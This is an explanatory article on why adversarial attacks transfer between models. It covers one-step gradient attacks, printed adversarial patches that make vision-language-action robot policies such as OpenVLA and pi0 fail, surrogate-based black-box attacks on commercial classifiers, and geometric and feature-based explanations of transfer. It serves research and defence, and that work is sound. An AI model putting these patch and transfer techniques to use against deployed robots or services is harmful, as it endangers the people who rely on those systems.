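# Why adversarial attacks transfer between AI models, and whether robot policies share the same weaknesses

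## Transferable attacks and robot policies: the background

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, often with high confidence, even though a person notices no difference. Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an input built to mislead one model frequently causes errors in others, including models whose inner workings the attacker has never had access to. Researchers first reported this for image classifiers in 2013, and they still disagree about why it happens. The question now matters more in practice because many robots run on large neural networks that share pretrained parts, and a weakness in one of those parts might show up in many robots at once.

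### Finding an adversarial example

Attacking a neural network uses much the same calculation as training it. Training computes the gradient of the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) with respect to the network's weights, then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead computes the gradient with respect to the input pixels and nudges them in the direction that raises the loss, leaving the weights unchanged. This requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients.

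Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and posed the attack as a search problem: given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, find the smallest change $r$ for which the classifier assigns $l$ to $x + r$, while every pixel stays within its legal range. For every sample they tried, in all the networks they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step:

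$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\epsilon$ the most any pixel value may change. The attack moves each value up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes have large effects by considering a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by at most 0.007 (about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, in the scaling they used) can shift the sum by roughly a thousand times the average weight size. Random noise lacks this effect because its positive and negative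 contributions to the sum mostly cancel. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that random noise five times the size of a known adversarial change typically misled classifiers on fewer than 5% of images.

Changing every pixel slightly is easy in a file and hard in a room, since the attacker would have to alter the camera's output. An adversarial patch suits physical scenes better. The attacker confines the change to a small area but may use any colours there, then prints the result and puts it in view. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, who built such patches for robots, write the altered frame as

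$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot R(\delta; T)$$

where $M$ equals 1 on the pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, $\delta$ is the patch, $R(\delta; T)$ is the patch after a random change $T$ of position, rotation or skew, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Optimising one $\delta$ over many frames and placements gives a pattern that works in scenes the attacker did not prepare for. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had already shown something similar for faint whole-image patterns: one fixed pattern misleads a classifier on most natural images, and it carries over to other networks as well.

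### How researchers noticed transfer

Adversarial images built for one network can also fool another, even one trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They split 60,000 training images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, and built adversarial images for the smaller network of the pair. When the changes were just large enough to fool that network, the other network trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of the images, and the network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. Noise of about the same strength caused roughly 2.5% errors. When they raised the distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for noise stayed below 3%. Goodfellow and colleagues added that models that misclassify the same adversarial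 example often agree on the wrong label, which is hard to explain as coincidence.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, turned the observation into an attack on commercial services. The attacker sends inputs to the model under attack, called the victim, and trains a surrogate model on its answers. The attacker then builds adversarial examples using the surrogate, whose gradients they can compute freely. With 800 queries and a simple logistic-regression surrogate, the researchers made a classifier hosted by Amazon mislabel 96.19% of the altered inputs and one hosted by Google mislabel 88.94%.

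The transfer rate varied widely, depending on both the model used to build the adversarial examples and the model attacked. More than 94% of examples transferred between logistic-regression models trained on different data, and at least 49% between neural networks. When Papernot and colleagues built examples on one kind of model and tested them on another, a neural network mislabelled between 0.82% and 38.27% of them, depending on the kind of model they were built on, and a decision tree mislabelled between 47.20% and 89.29%.

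Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects it less than its owner might hope. A black-box attack is one made without access to the victim's weights and gradients. Papernot and colleagues allowed the attacker to query the victim, but studies of robots often rule that out too. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimise a patch on one robot's control model and try it on four others without using those models' weights, gradients or behaviour.

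### From camera image to motor command

A policy is the model that turns a robot's observations into actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs: developers take a network pretrained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The policy receives a camera image $x$ and a written instruction $c$, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and returns a motor command $y$. Lu and colleagues write OpenVLA, a widely used open model, as a chain of functions:

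$$y = f_{\mathrm{act}}(f_{\mathrm{llm}}([f_{\mathrm{prj}}(f_{\mathrm{v}}(x)),\ \mathrm{tok}(c)]))$$

The vision encoder $f_{\mathrm{v}}$ converts the image into a set of vectors that describe its regions. OpenVLA joins the outputs of two pretrained encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The projector $f_{\mathrm{prj}}$ maps the image vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model $f_{\mathrm{llm}}$, which in OpenVLA is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, processes them together with the instruction, which $\mathrm{tok}$ splits into tokens (word pieces). The action head $f_{\mathrm{act}}$ converts the language model's internal state into a command. For an arm with a gripper, this is usually seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it and one to open or close the gripper. A patch in the image enters at the vision encoder and changes the command only if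 its effect persists through every later part. To measure this effect while optimising a patch, Lu and colleagues rely mainly on the projector's output, and Liu and colleagues on the last internal state before the command.

Policies differ most in how they produce the command. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a policy that predicts commands as discrete tokens. The developers divide the range of each number in the command into 256 bins, assign each bin a token by overwriting the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary, and train the model to predict the right token as it once predicted the next word. The bins span the 1st to 99th percentiles of the commands in the training data, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025). If that span were two centimetres for forward motion, neighbouring tokens would differ by less than a tenth of a millimetre. For an attacker, such a policy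 is much like an image classifier that chooses one of 256 labels for each of the command's seven numbers.

The policy in *$\pi_0$* (2024) generates continuous actions by flow matching. It combines a pretrained vision-language model with a separate set of 300 million weights, the action expert, for 3.3 billion in all. During training, the developers mix a recorded sequence of actions $A$ with random noise $z$,

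$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1 - \tau) z,$$

and train the action expert to predict $A - z$, the direction that leads from the noise to the action. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction $v_\theta$ in $K$ small steps:

$$A^{\tau + 1/K} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{K}\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

where $o$ stands for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The result is an action chunk, a short run of future commands. Here the attacker has no label to flip, and earlier work had found $\pi_0$ notably resistant to simple attacks. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, attribute the resistance to attacks that ignored the stepwise process. Their own patch, which they optimised with white-box access to disturb the first of ten steps, made $\pi_0$ fail at almost everything it could otherwise do.

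The two designs overlap. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a policy that learns jointly from action tokens and flow matching. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, keeps the original backbone but outputs continuous commands in chunks of eight. World action models (WAMs) also predict how the scene will change and use that prediction to generate actions.

### Closed-loop control and the LIBERO benchmark

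Unlike an image classifier, which answers once, a robot policy works in a closed loop. It issues a command, the arm moves, and the camera records the new scene, which becomes the next input. An error therefore alters later inputs too, and modest errors can add up. Tae and Lee found that their optimised patch moved the commands of $\pi_0$ by an average of 8.5% of the largest possible deviation, against 3.6% for a random patch. The difference in failures was much larger, with the optimised patch breaking 99.8% of the tasks that the policy could otherwise do and the random patch 3.7%.

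A patch can also cause failures after it is removed. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed the patch from OpenVLA-OFT's view five chunks, or two seconds, after it had begun to change the commands measurably. Starting from the positions it had reached, the policy completed only 36.2% of a set of long tasks, compared with 95.7% after a random patch and 89.9% after errors of the same size in random directions.

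Much of the evidence on attacks comes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks that *LIBERO* (2023) introduced for research on lifelong learning. Attack studies use four suites of ten tasks:

- Spatial varies where things are, so that the robot has to tell objects apart by their position.
- Object asks for a different object to be picked up and placed in each task.
- Goal keeps the objects and the layout the same and changes what the robot should do with them.
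- Long contains tasks with several stages. It is the ten-task part of a larger original suite, LIBERO-100, whose other ninety tasks serve for pretraining.

A trial succeeds if the robot finishes the task within a step limit. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) allows 220 steps for Spatial and 520 for Long, and runs 50 trials per task, or 500 per suite. Lu, Liu, Tae and their co-authors run 100 per suite. If trials are independent, the standard error over 100 trials is about 5 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time and 3 points for one that succeeds 90% of the time, so small differences in a single suite could easily be due to chance.

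Policies that are not under attack score close to the maximum on LIBERO. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) lists a best average of 99.6%, so most failures under attack can be attributed to the attack. High scores are a poor guide to robustness, though. PatchWAM, the policy that paper introduces, scores 98.4% on LIBERO. When trained only on data from the original LIBERO, it scores 80.2% on LIBERO-Plus, a variant that makes non-adversarial changes to the camera, the robot's starting position and other conditions.

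### Measuring an attack, and the random-patch control

The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task, and the failure rate is the rest. Tae and Lee also use a relative measure, the share of the policy's normal successes that an attack destroys:

$$\text{relative attack success} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{attacked}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

If a policy completes 80% of its trials undisturbed and 60% under attack, success has fallen by 20 percentage points, the failure rate is 40% and the relative attack success is 25%. Relative attack success can be negative. Tae and Lee report −2.2% for one patch on one suite, which works out as 93 successes in 100 trials with the patch and 91 without it, and is surely sampling noise. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a second score that also counts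 successful trials in which the patch slowed the robot down, which raises the figure from 58.0% to 75.8% in one setting. Because measures differ, it helps to check which one each paper uses before comparing their numbers.

None of these measures separates the harm caused by optimising a patch from the harm caused by having any strange object in view. Experimenters can separate them with a random-patch control, which repeats the trials with an unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place. Suppose that a policy completes 95% of its tasks undisturbed, 70% with a random patch, and 40% with an adversarial patch optimised on a different policy. Success drops by 55 points, but covering or cluttering the view accounts for 25 of them, so only the remaining 30 count as transfer. If the policy instead completes 68% of its tasks with the adversarial patch, success still drops by 27 points, a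 relative attack success of 28%. But the patch does only 2 points more harm than a random one, so the experiment gives no good evidence of transfer.

With faint whole-image changes this correction hardly matters, because noise of that size does almost nothing. With patches it can be large, as these measured success rates show (in per cent, with drops in percentage points):

| Policy and source | Clean | Random patch | Optimised patch | Drop from clean | Drop beyond random patch |
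|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, four suites (Liu and colleagues) | 95.5 | 62.25 | 32.5 | 63.0 | 29.75 |
| LaWAM, four suites (Liu and colleagues) | 99.0 | 92.25 | 36.75 | 62.25 | 55.5 |
| OpenVLA, Long (Wu and colleagues) | 54.2 | 24.2 | 0.8 | 53.4 | 23.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long (Wu and colleagues) | 91.0 | 80.0 | 9.0 | 82.0 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues built their patch on one world action model, FastWAM, and transferred it to another, LaWAM. The two models lose almost the same amount relative to clean performance, but LaWAM loses nearly twice as much relative to performance with a random patch. Any square of that size under the target object disrupts FastWAM, so optimisation has less performance left to remove. The difference therefore doesn't show that the patch suits LaWAM better. In the Spatial suite, FastWAM completed 55% of trials with the random patch and 58% with one of the two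 optimised patches, so optimisation explains none of the 40-point fall from clean performance there.

The subtraction can make a very effective attack look weak, as the two OpenVLA rows show. Base OpenVLA completes only 24.2% of tasks with a random patch, so an optimised patch can lower its success rate by at most another 24.2 points, and it lowers it by nearly that much. The three success rates are therefore best read together.

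The control also has to come from the same experiment as the attack. On $\pi_0$, Tae and Lee's random patch, which fills about 2% of the wrist camera's view, eliminated 3.7% of normal successes. Liu and colleagues' random patch, a 25-centimetre square under the target object, eliminated 18%. Some studies leave the control out. The main comparison in Lu and colleagues, for example, includes undisturbed performance and earlier attacks alongside the new patch, but no random patch.

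### Five kinds of transfer

*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of work on classifiers, ranks three kinds of transfer from easiest to hardest: to a network with the same architecture but different training data, to a network with a different architecture, and to a network for a different task. For robot policies, it helps to separate transfer into five cases.

- Across inputs, the policy and the task stay the same, and the patch meets new camera frames. This is what "universal" usually means at a minimum.
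- Across tasks, the policy stays the same while the instruction, the objects or the layout change.
- Across fine-tuned variants, surrogate and victim descend from the same pretrained model, as OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT do.
- Across architectures, the victim has a different backbone or generates its actions in another way.
- Across bodies, the victim controls a different arm or gripper, or has other cameras or another command format.

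An adversarial patch that transfers well across tasks may still have little effect on the next version of the same model. Tae and Lee optimised their patch for $\pi_0$ on the Spatial suite alone, and it eliminated at least 99.6% of normal successes in each of the other three suites. On $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor of $\pi_0$, the same patch eliminated only 0.4%. A patch with sides twice as long eliminated 8.9%, but a random patch of that size eliminated 6.5%.

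Papers often mix these cases, sometimes within one average. Liu and colleagues optimised their patches on Long, so their Long result for LaWAM tests only a change of policy. LaWAM's success rate there was 98% undisturbed, 82% with a random patch, and 19% with the stronger of their two patches. Their Object result for LaWAM (100%, 100% and 16%) tests a change of both policy and tasks, and the four-suite average combines the two kinds of test. None of these results involves a change of body, because LIBERO's tasks all use the same simulated arm. When a patch transfers between two policies in LIBERO, it may be exploiting something the networks have in common, or something about the single arm and style of scene that both learned from.

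## Shared training data and similar decision boundaries

The oldest explanation of transfer is geometric. An image with $n$ pixel values is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, separated by its decision boundary. An adversarial change is a short step that carries an image across the surrogate's boundary. If another model learned the same task from similar data, its boundary probably runs close to the surrogate's, so a step that goes slightly past the surrogate's boundary is likely to cross both.

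*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists similar decision boundaries and overlapping regions of adversarial inputs as separate explanations for why attacks transfer. The two explanations are nearly the same, since models whose boundaries nearly coincide misclassify mostly the same inputs.

### How much damage survives transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how far a transferred step raises the victim's loss. Let $g_s$ and $g_v$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the victim's losses with respect to the input. A small change $\delta$ raises the victim's loss by about $\delta \cdot g_v$. The attacker cannot compute $g_v$, and so takes the step that most raises the surrogate's loss. If the step may have a total length of at most $\epsilon$ (the square root of the summed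 squares of the pixel changes), the best choice runs along the surrogate's gradient:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert}$$

Substituting this into $\delta \cdot g_v$ gives

$$\Delta \ell_v \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_v}{\lVert g_s \rVert} = \epsilon\,\lVert g_v \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, because the attacker uses only its direction. An attacker with white-box access to the victim would have $\cos\theta = 1$ and achieve the maximum, $\epsilon \lVert g_v \rVert$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that survives transfer.

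To see this in numbers, take a step of length 2 and a victim that gives the correct label a probability of 90%. With the usual loss, minus the logarithm of that probability, its loss starts at about 0.105. These are invented values:

| Case | Cosine | Victim's gradient size | Rise in loss | Probability of correct label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack built on the victim itself | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 2% |
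| Well-aligned surrogate | 0.6 | 2 | 2.4 | 8% |
| Poorly aligned surrogate | 0.02 | 2 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Poorly aligned surrogate, very sensitive victim | 0.02 | 60 | 2.4 | 8% |

The last row shows that a small cosine does not guarantee safety. The victim model there is thirty times as sensitive to its input as an ordinary one, so the poorly aligned attack harms it as much as the well-aligned attack harms the ordinary model.

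The same reasoning applies, with a different sum, if the attacker instead faces a limit on how much each pixel can change, as in the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Each pixel adds the size of the victim's gradient at that pixel if the two models' gradients have the same sign there, and subtracts it if they have opposite signs.

In a space of 150,528 pixel values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.02 is small but still well above chance. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the gradients of five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They found average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04 and described the gradients as almost perpendicular.

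Because of this weak alignment, their attacks needed much larger changes to fool other networks than to fool the one they were built on. The tests used 100 photographs that all five networks had classified correctly. With a typical change of 1.2 to 1.6 per pixel value (on a scale of 0 to 255), the altered images fooled the network they were built on every time, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. With a typical change of about 23, the other networks got only 5% to 39% right. They got 67% to 86% right with random noise of the same strength, so most of the damage came from the direction of the change.

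A change that large is well outside the range where a straight-line approximation is reliable. To see what happens further out, Liu and colleagues took one photograph and mapped each network's answers over a plane through it, with one axis along one network's gradient and the other in a random direction. The five networks gave the correct label in closely matching regions. Networks can therefore have nearly perpendicular gradients and closely matching boundaries, because a gradient describes the slope at one point, while the position of the boundary depends on how the loss behaves along the whole path to it.

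### Measuring the boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, directly measured the distance between models' decision boundaries. They started from a test input and moved in a straight line until one model's answer changed, then did the same for a second model along the same line. The difference between the two distances is the gap between the boundaries in that direction. They tried three directions: towards the nearest test input of another class, towards an adversarial example, and at random. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and, separately, to detect Android malware.

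For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from a data point to the first boundary. In the adversarial direction, one neural network's boundary lay on average 1.64 from a digit and a second network's boundary only 0.32 from the first. The attacks had a length of 5, enough to cross both. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by including adversarial examples in its training data, widened the gap only to 0.63. The gaps were much larger, however, in adversarial directions computed on the support vector machine.

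If boundaries lie this close, many different steps should cross both. Tramèr and colleagues counted them by looking for as many mutually perpendicular steps as possible that each raise the surrogate's loss by at least $\gamma$, an amount large enough to cause an error. A step of length $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon \lVert g_s \rVert$ times its cosine with the gradient. For perpendicular steps, the squares of these cosines cannot add up to more than 1, so $k$ steps can all have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ but no more. It follows that the largest possible number is

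$$k = \left\lfloor \left( \frac{\epsilon \lVert g_s \rVert}{\gamma} \right)^{2} \right\rfloor$$

up to the number of input dimensions. If a fifth of the greatest possible rise is enough to cause an error, there are 25 such steps.

They then tested the steps on real networks. For two fully connected networks trained on digits, they found an average of 44 perpendicular steps that fooled the surrogate, of which 25 also fooled the victim. Random combinations of the steps, at the same length, fooled the surrogate in 99% of cases and the victim in 89%, so these adversarial inputs fill a continuous region, known as an adversarial subspace. The more dimensions this subspace has, the more likely it is to overlap with another model's.

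The figure of about 25 dimensions applies only to that pair of networks. For two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, there were 15 dimensions on the surrogate and 2 on the victim. Random combinations still fooled the victim 63% of the time, so transfer was common even with a much smaller shared subspace.

### What the training data can explain

Tramèr and colleagues looked for a cause of similar decision boundaries in the data. In a task with two classes, one can average the inputs in each class and compute the direction from one average to the other without using a model. They asked when shifting an input along this direction, towards the opposite class, would fool a classifier of the form $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ computes features of the input and $w$ weights them. Most neural networks have this form, where $\phi$ is every layer but the last.

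Their sufficient condition has two parts. First, $w$ must point at least partly along the line between the two classes' average features. Let $\Delta$ be the cosine between them, which must be large compared with the classifier's error rate. Second, the shift must survive the feature mapping. If $r$ is the shift in the input and $\delta_\phi$ is half the vector between the average features, one can split the resulting movement into a part along that line and a part at right angles to it:

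$$\phi(x + r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp}$$

The classifier makes errors if, on average over the data,

$$\mathbb{E}(-y\alpha) \ \geq\ 1 + \frac{1 - \Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}\lvert\beta\rvert$$

where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the class. In words, the shift has to move the features at least half of the way between the two averages, plus an allowance for sideways movement that grows as $w$ points further off the line. The theorem guarantees only that some errors occur, without saying how many.

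The researchers found that every accurate linear or quadratic model for telling a 3 from a 7 met the first part of the condition. A shift of length 4 cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. The accuracy of a convolutional network fell only from 99.9% to 76%, and it was the only one of the four models that failed the second part. Simple statistics of the data can therefore explain much of the transfer between simple models, but probably less of the transfer between the deeper networks that people now use.

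They also built a case in which transfer fails. They altered two pixels at the centre of each digit so that the two had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can tell the digits apart by multiplying the two pixels together, but a linear model can't, so it relies on the rest of the image. Each model was still easy to fool with its own attack (changing whether the two pixels' signs matched, in the quadratic case), but neither attack worked on the other model. On the original digits, attacks had transferred between these two kinds of model more than 60% of the time.

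Both models in this example learned from the same images, so shared data are not sufficient for transfer. Identical data are not necessary either, since Szegedy and colleagues had already found transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. Transfer seems to depend on whether the models rely on the same patterns, which similar data make more likely.

### The victim's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity

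In the first-order formula, the victim's gradient size $\lVert g_v \rVert$ does not depend on the surrogate at all. Demontis and colleagues treat it as a measure of the victim's intrinsic vulnerability, and it is the first of three metrics that they propose:

- The size of the victim's input gradient sets the most that any small attack can achieve.
- Gradient alignment, the cosine in the formula, determines how much of that maximum a given surrogate delivers.
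- The variability of the surrogate's loss is the variance of its loss at an input when the attacker retrains it on fresh samples from the same source. If the loss changes a lot from one sample to the next, an attack probably exploits a quirk of one training run.

To test these, they trained classifiers to tell an 8 from a 9, using 5,900 images for each victim and 5,900 different images for each surrogate. They trained most types of model in two versions, a complex one that could fit the data closely and a simpler one limited by regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The simpler victims had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. However, gradient sizes can only be meaningfully compared within one type of model. The complex logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the models they attacked this way, but it was not the most vulnerable.

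Simplicity had the opposite effect in surrogates. For every type of model tested, attacks built on the simpler version transferred better. This is because a complex surrogate has a jagged loss surface, so the search for an adversarial example can stop at a nearby peak that exists only in that surrogate. A simple surrogate has a smoother surface, so the search continues to a point that other models also get wrong. Attacks built on simple surrogates tend to need larger changes to the image. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the images worked about as well, so an attacker may not need much data.

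Model pairs with more closely aligned gradients, measured by cosine, also had more similar adversarial changes, and attacks transferred between them lost less of their white-box error rate. Experiments with Android malware gave broadly the same results. Random forests have no gradient but can still be fragile, because they combine many decision trees whose outputs jump at fixed thresholds. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, so changing that pixel from 0 to 0.028 was enough to change the tree's output. Attacks built on other models fooled these forests easily on digits, where nearly every pixel changed a little, and much less easily on malware, where the attacker could alter only a few features.

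### Forcing a chosen error

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer. In ImageNet experiments by Liu and colleagues, untargeted attacks built on one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label on another network only 0% to 4% of the time, although they always worked on the network they were built on. Larger changes to the image did not help targeted attacks transfer.

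The geometry helps explain why untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to move an input out of the correct label's region, and the edge of that region lies in a similar place for different networks. A targeted attack has to move the input into the region of one chosen label on both networks, and the networks differ much more in which labels they assign beyond that edge. On the plane that the researchers mapped, no network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attack within that plane could not reach most targets.

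The networks' predictions beyond the decision boundary partly agree. When two networks both misclassified an image, they assigned it the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. A few wrong labels were common across all the networks. "Jigsaw puzzle" made up 7% to 15% of the predictions on most of them, but two networks that each predicted it 15% of the time independently would agree on it in only about 2% of cases.

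An attacker can exploit this partial agreement by building one image to fool several surrogates at once. When the researchers used four networks as surrogates, a fifth gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the images. They also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 76% of the targeted images built on several networks, but gave labels close to the intended one to only 18%. For targeted images built on a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%.

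Current attacks often don't use labels. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), for example, attacks commercial models that accept both images and text. It brings the altered image's internal features closer to those of a chosen target.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most of these results come from experiments on digits or decade-old networks. The clearest recent test of shared training data is by Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, varying the architecture, pretraining and training data independently, and compared pairs that shared one of these with pairs that didn't. Sharing training data made attacks transfer more often, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the attack. With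 an attack optimised to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, it raised the success rate of transferred attacks by 19 percentage points. With AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, the increase was only 3 points, and sharing an architecture mattered far more.

Average transfer in that study was modest, at 7% for AutoAttack and 20% for the other attack, but the detectors were still vulnerable. When Mamede and colleagues chose the most damaging surrogate and attack for each image, 64% of images got past the victim, even with surrogates excluded if they had the victim's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. The 64% figure is an upper bound, because a real attacker would not know in advance which surrogate to choose.

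Gradient alignment has predicted transfer fairly well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares maps of the image regions to which classifiers are sensitive. The maps were similar only when both classifiers were adversarially trained, and attacks also transferred better between those pairs. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the same pattern with larger networks. Adversarially trained victims classified 48% of images correctly when the attack came from ordinary surrogates, and 13% when it came from adversarially trained ones. For ordinary victims, the figures were 33% and 27%. These accuracies also reflect errors that the victims would make on unaltered images, so comparing surrogates against the same victims is safer than comparing the two groups of victims.

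*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) reports almost no relation between gradient cosine and damage (rank correlation 0.20, p = 0.70), but this is weak evidence against the formula. The study covers only a handful of model pairs, and the researchers later concluded that a flaw in their surrogate had probably produced the differences in damage they were trying to explain.

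*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also gives some support to the advice to use simple surrogates. The surrogates with the strongest preference for simple patterns gave the most effective attacks, although one intermediate setting broke the trend. Robustness is a less reliable guide to choosing a surrogate. Across 68 defended models, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds no consistent relation between how well a surrogate resists attack and how well attacks built on it transfer. This does not contradict Awad and colleagues, who compared defended surrogates with undefended ones.

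The claim that simpler victims are safer needs the most revision. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that lowering the learning rate in training, which makes the victim's loss surface less smooth, improved its resistance to transferred attacks by up to 64%. Smoother victims did better against attackers who query the model repeatedly. The first-order formula is consistent with both the transfer finding and the earlier result. A less smooth victim may have a larger gradient that is also less aligned with the surrogate's, so the product of the gradient's size and the cosine between the two gradients can fall. Zimmer and Karame's theoretical bound does not settle the question, because with everything else fixed, it rises as the victim becomes less smooth. Their argument therefore depends on alignment falling enough to offset that rise.

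### Why gradients align at all

The formula gives the expected transfer for a known angle between two gradients, but it doesn't explain what determines that angle. Recent theory often assumes alignment. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* assumes a relation between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients to show that its method helps. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes that the decision boundaries of different models agree near natural images and diverge further away. The maps from 2016 are consistent with that assumption, but they covered only one photograph.

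Shared training data partly explains why attacks transfer, as the experiments with class averages show. But a large network could separate the same classes in many ways, and high accuracy doesn't determine the direction in which its loss rises fastest, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why separately trained networks rely on the same patterns. They may all learn non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but can be reversed by a small change to the input. Or they may come to represent images internally in similar ways.

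## Non-robust features

Separately trained networks would have aligned gradients if they had learned to rely on the same fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that they do learn the same patterns. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for a person to notice. An attack finds a small change to the image that reverses some of these patterns. The patterns come from the images, so other networks trained on similar images will probably learn them too, and the same change then misleads those networks.

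The rival view is that adversarial examples come from defects in a particular model, such as overfitting, which better training would remove. Ilyas and colleagues think their account also explains why Tramèr and colleagues found overlapping adversarial subspaces, because the directions that models share are the ones that reverse patterns they have all learned.

It is hard to say what the patterns look like. One candidate is fine, high-frequency detail, which people barely see, though it correlates with what a picture shows. Zhang and colleagues list sensitivity to such detail among the proposed causes of adversarial examples, but they add that networks are also vulnerable to changes in coarse, low-frequency content.

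### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues work with two classes, so that the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

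$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, for example all changes up to a certain length. A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary images, but under attack the correlation turns negative, so on average the feature points to the wrong class.

Two equally useful features can differ in robustness. If a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the worst change of length $\epsilon$ lowers $y \cdot f(x)$ by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert$, which reduces the feature's usefulness from $\rho$ to $\rho - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert$. Because the feature has variance 1, $\lVert w \rVert$ equals $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the images in the direction of $w$. If $\rho$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.5, usefulness under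 attack is 0.25 when the images vary a lot in that direction ($\sigma = 2$) and −0.5 when they vary little ($\sigma = 0.5$). Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for using the more robust feature, since both predict the label equally well on unaltered images.

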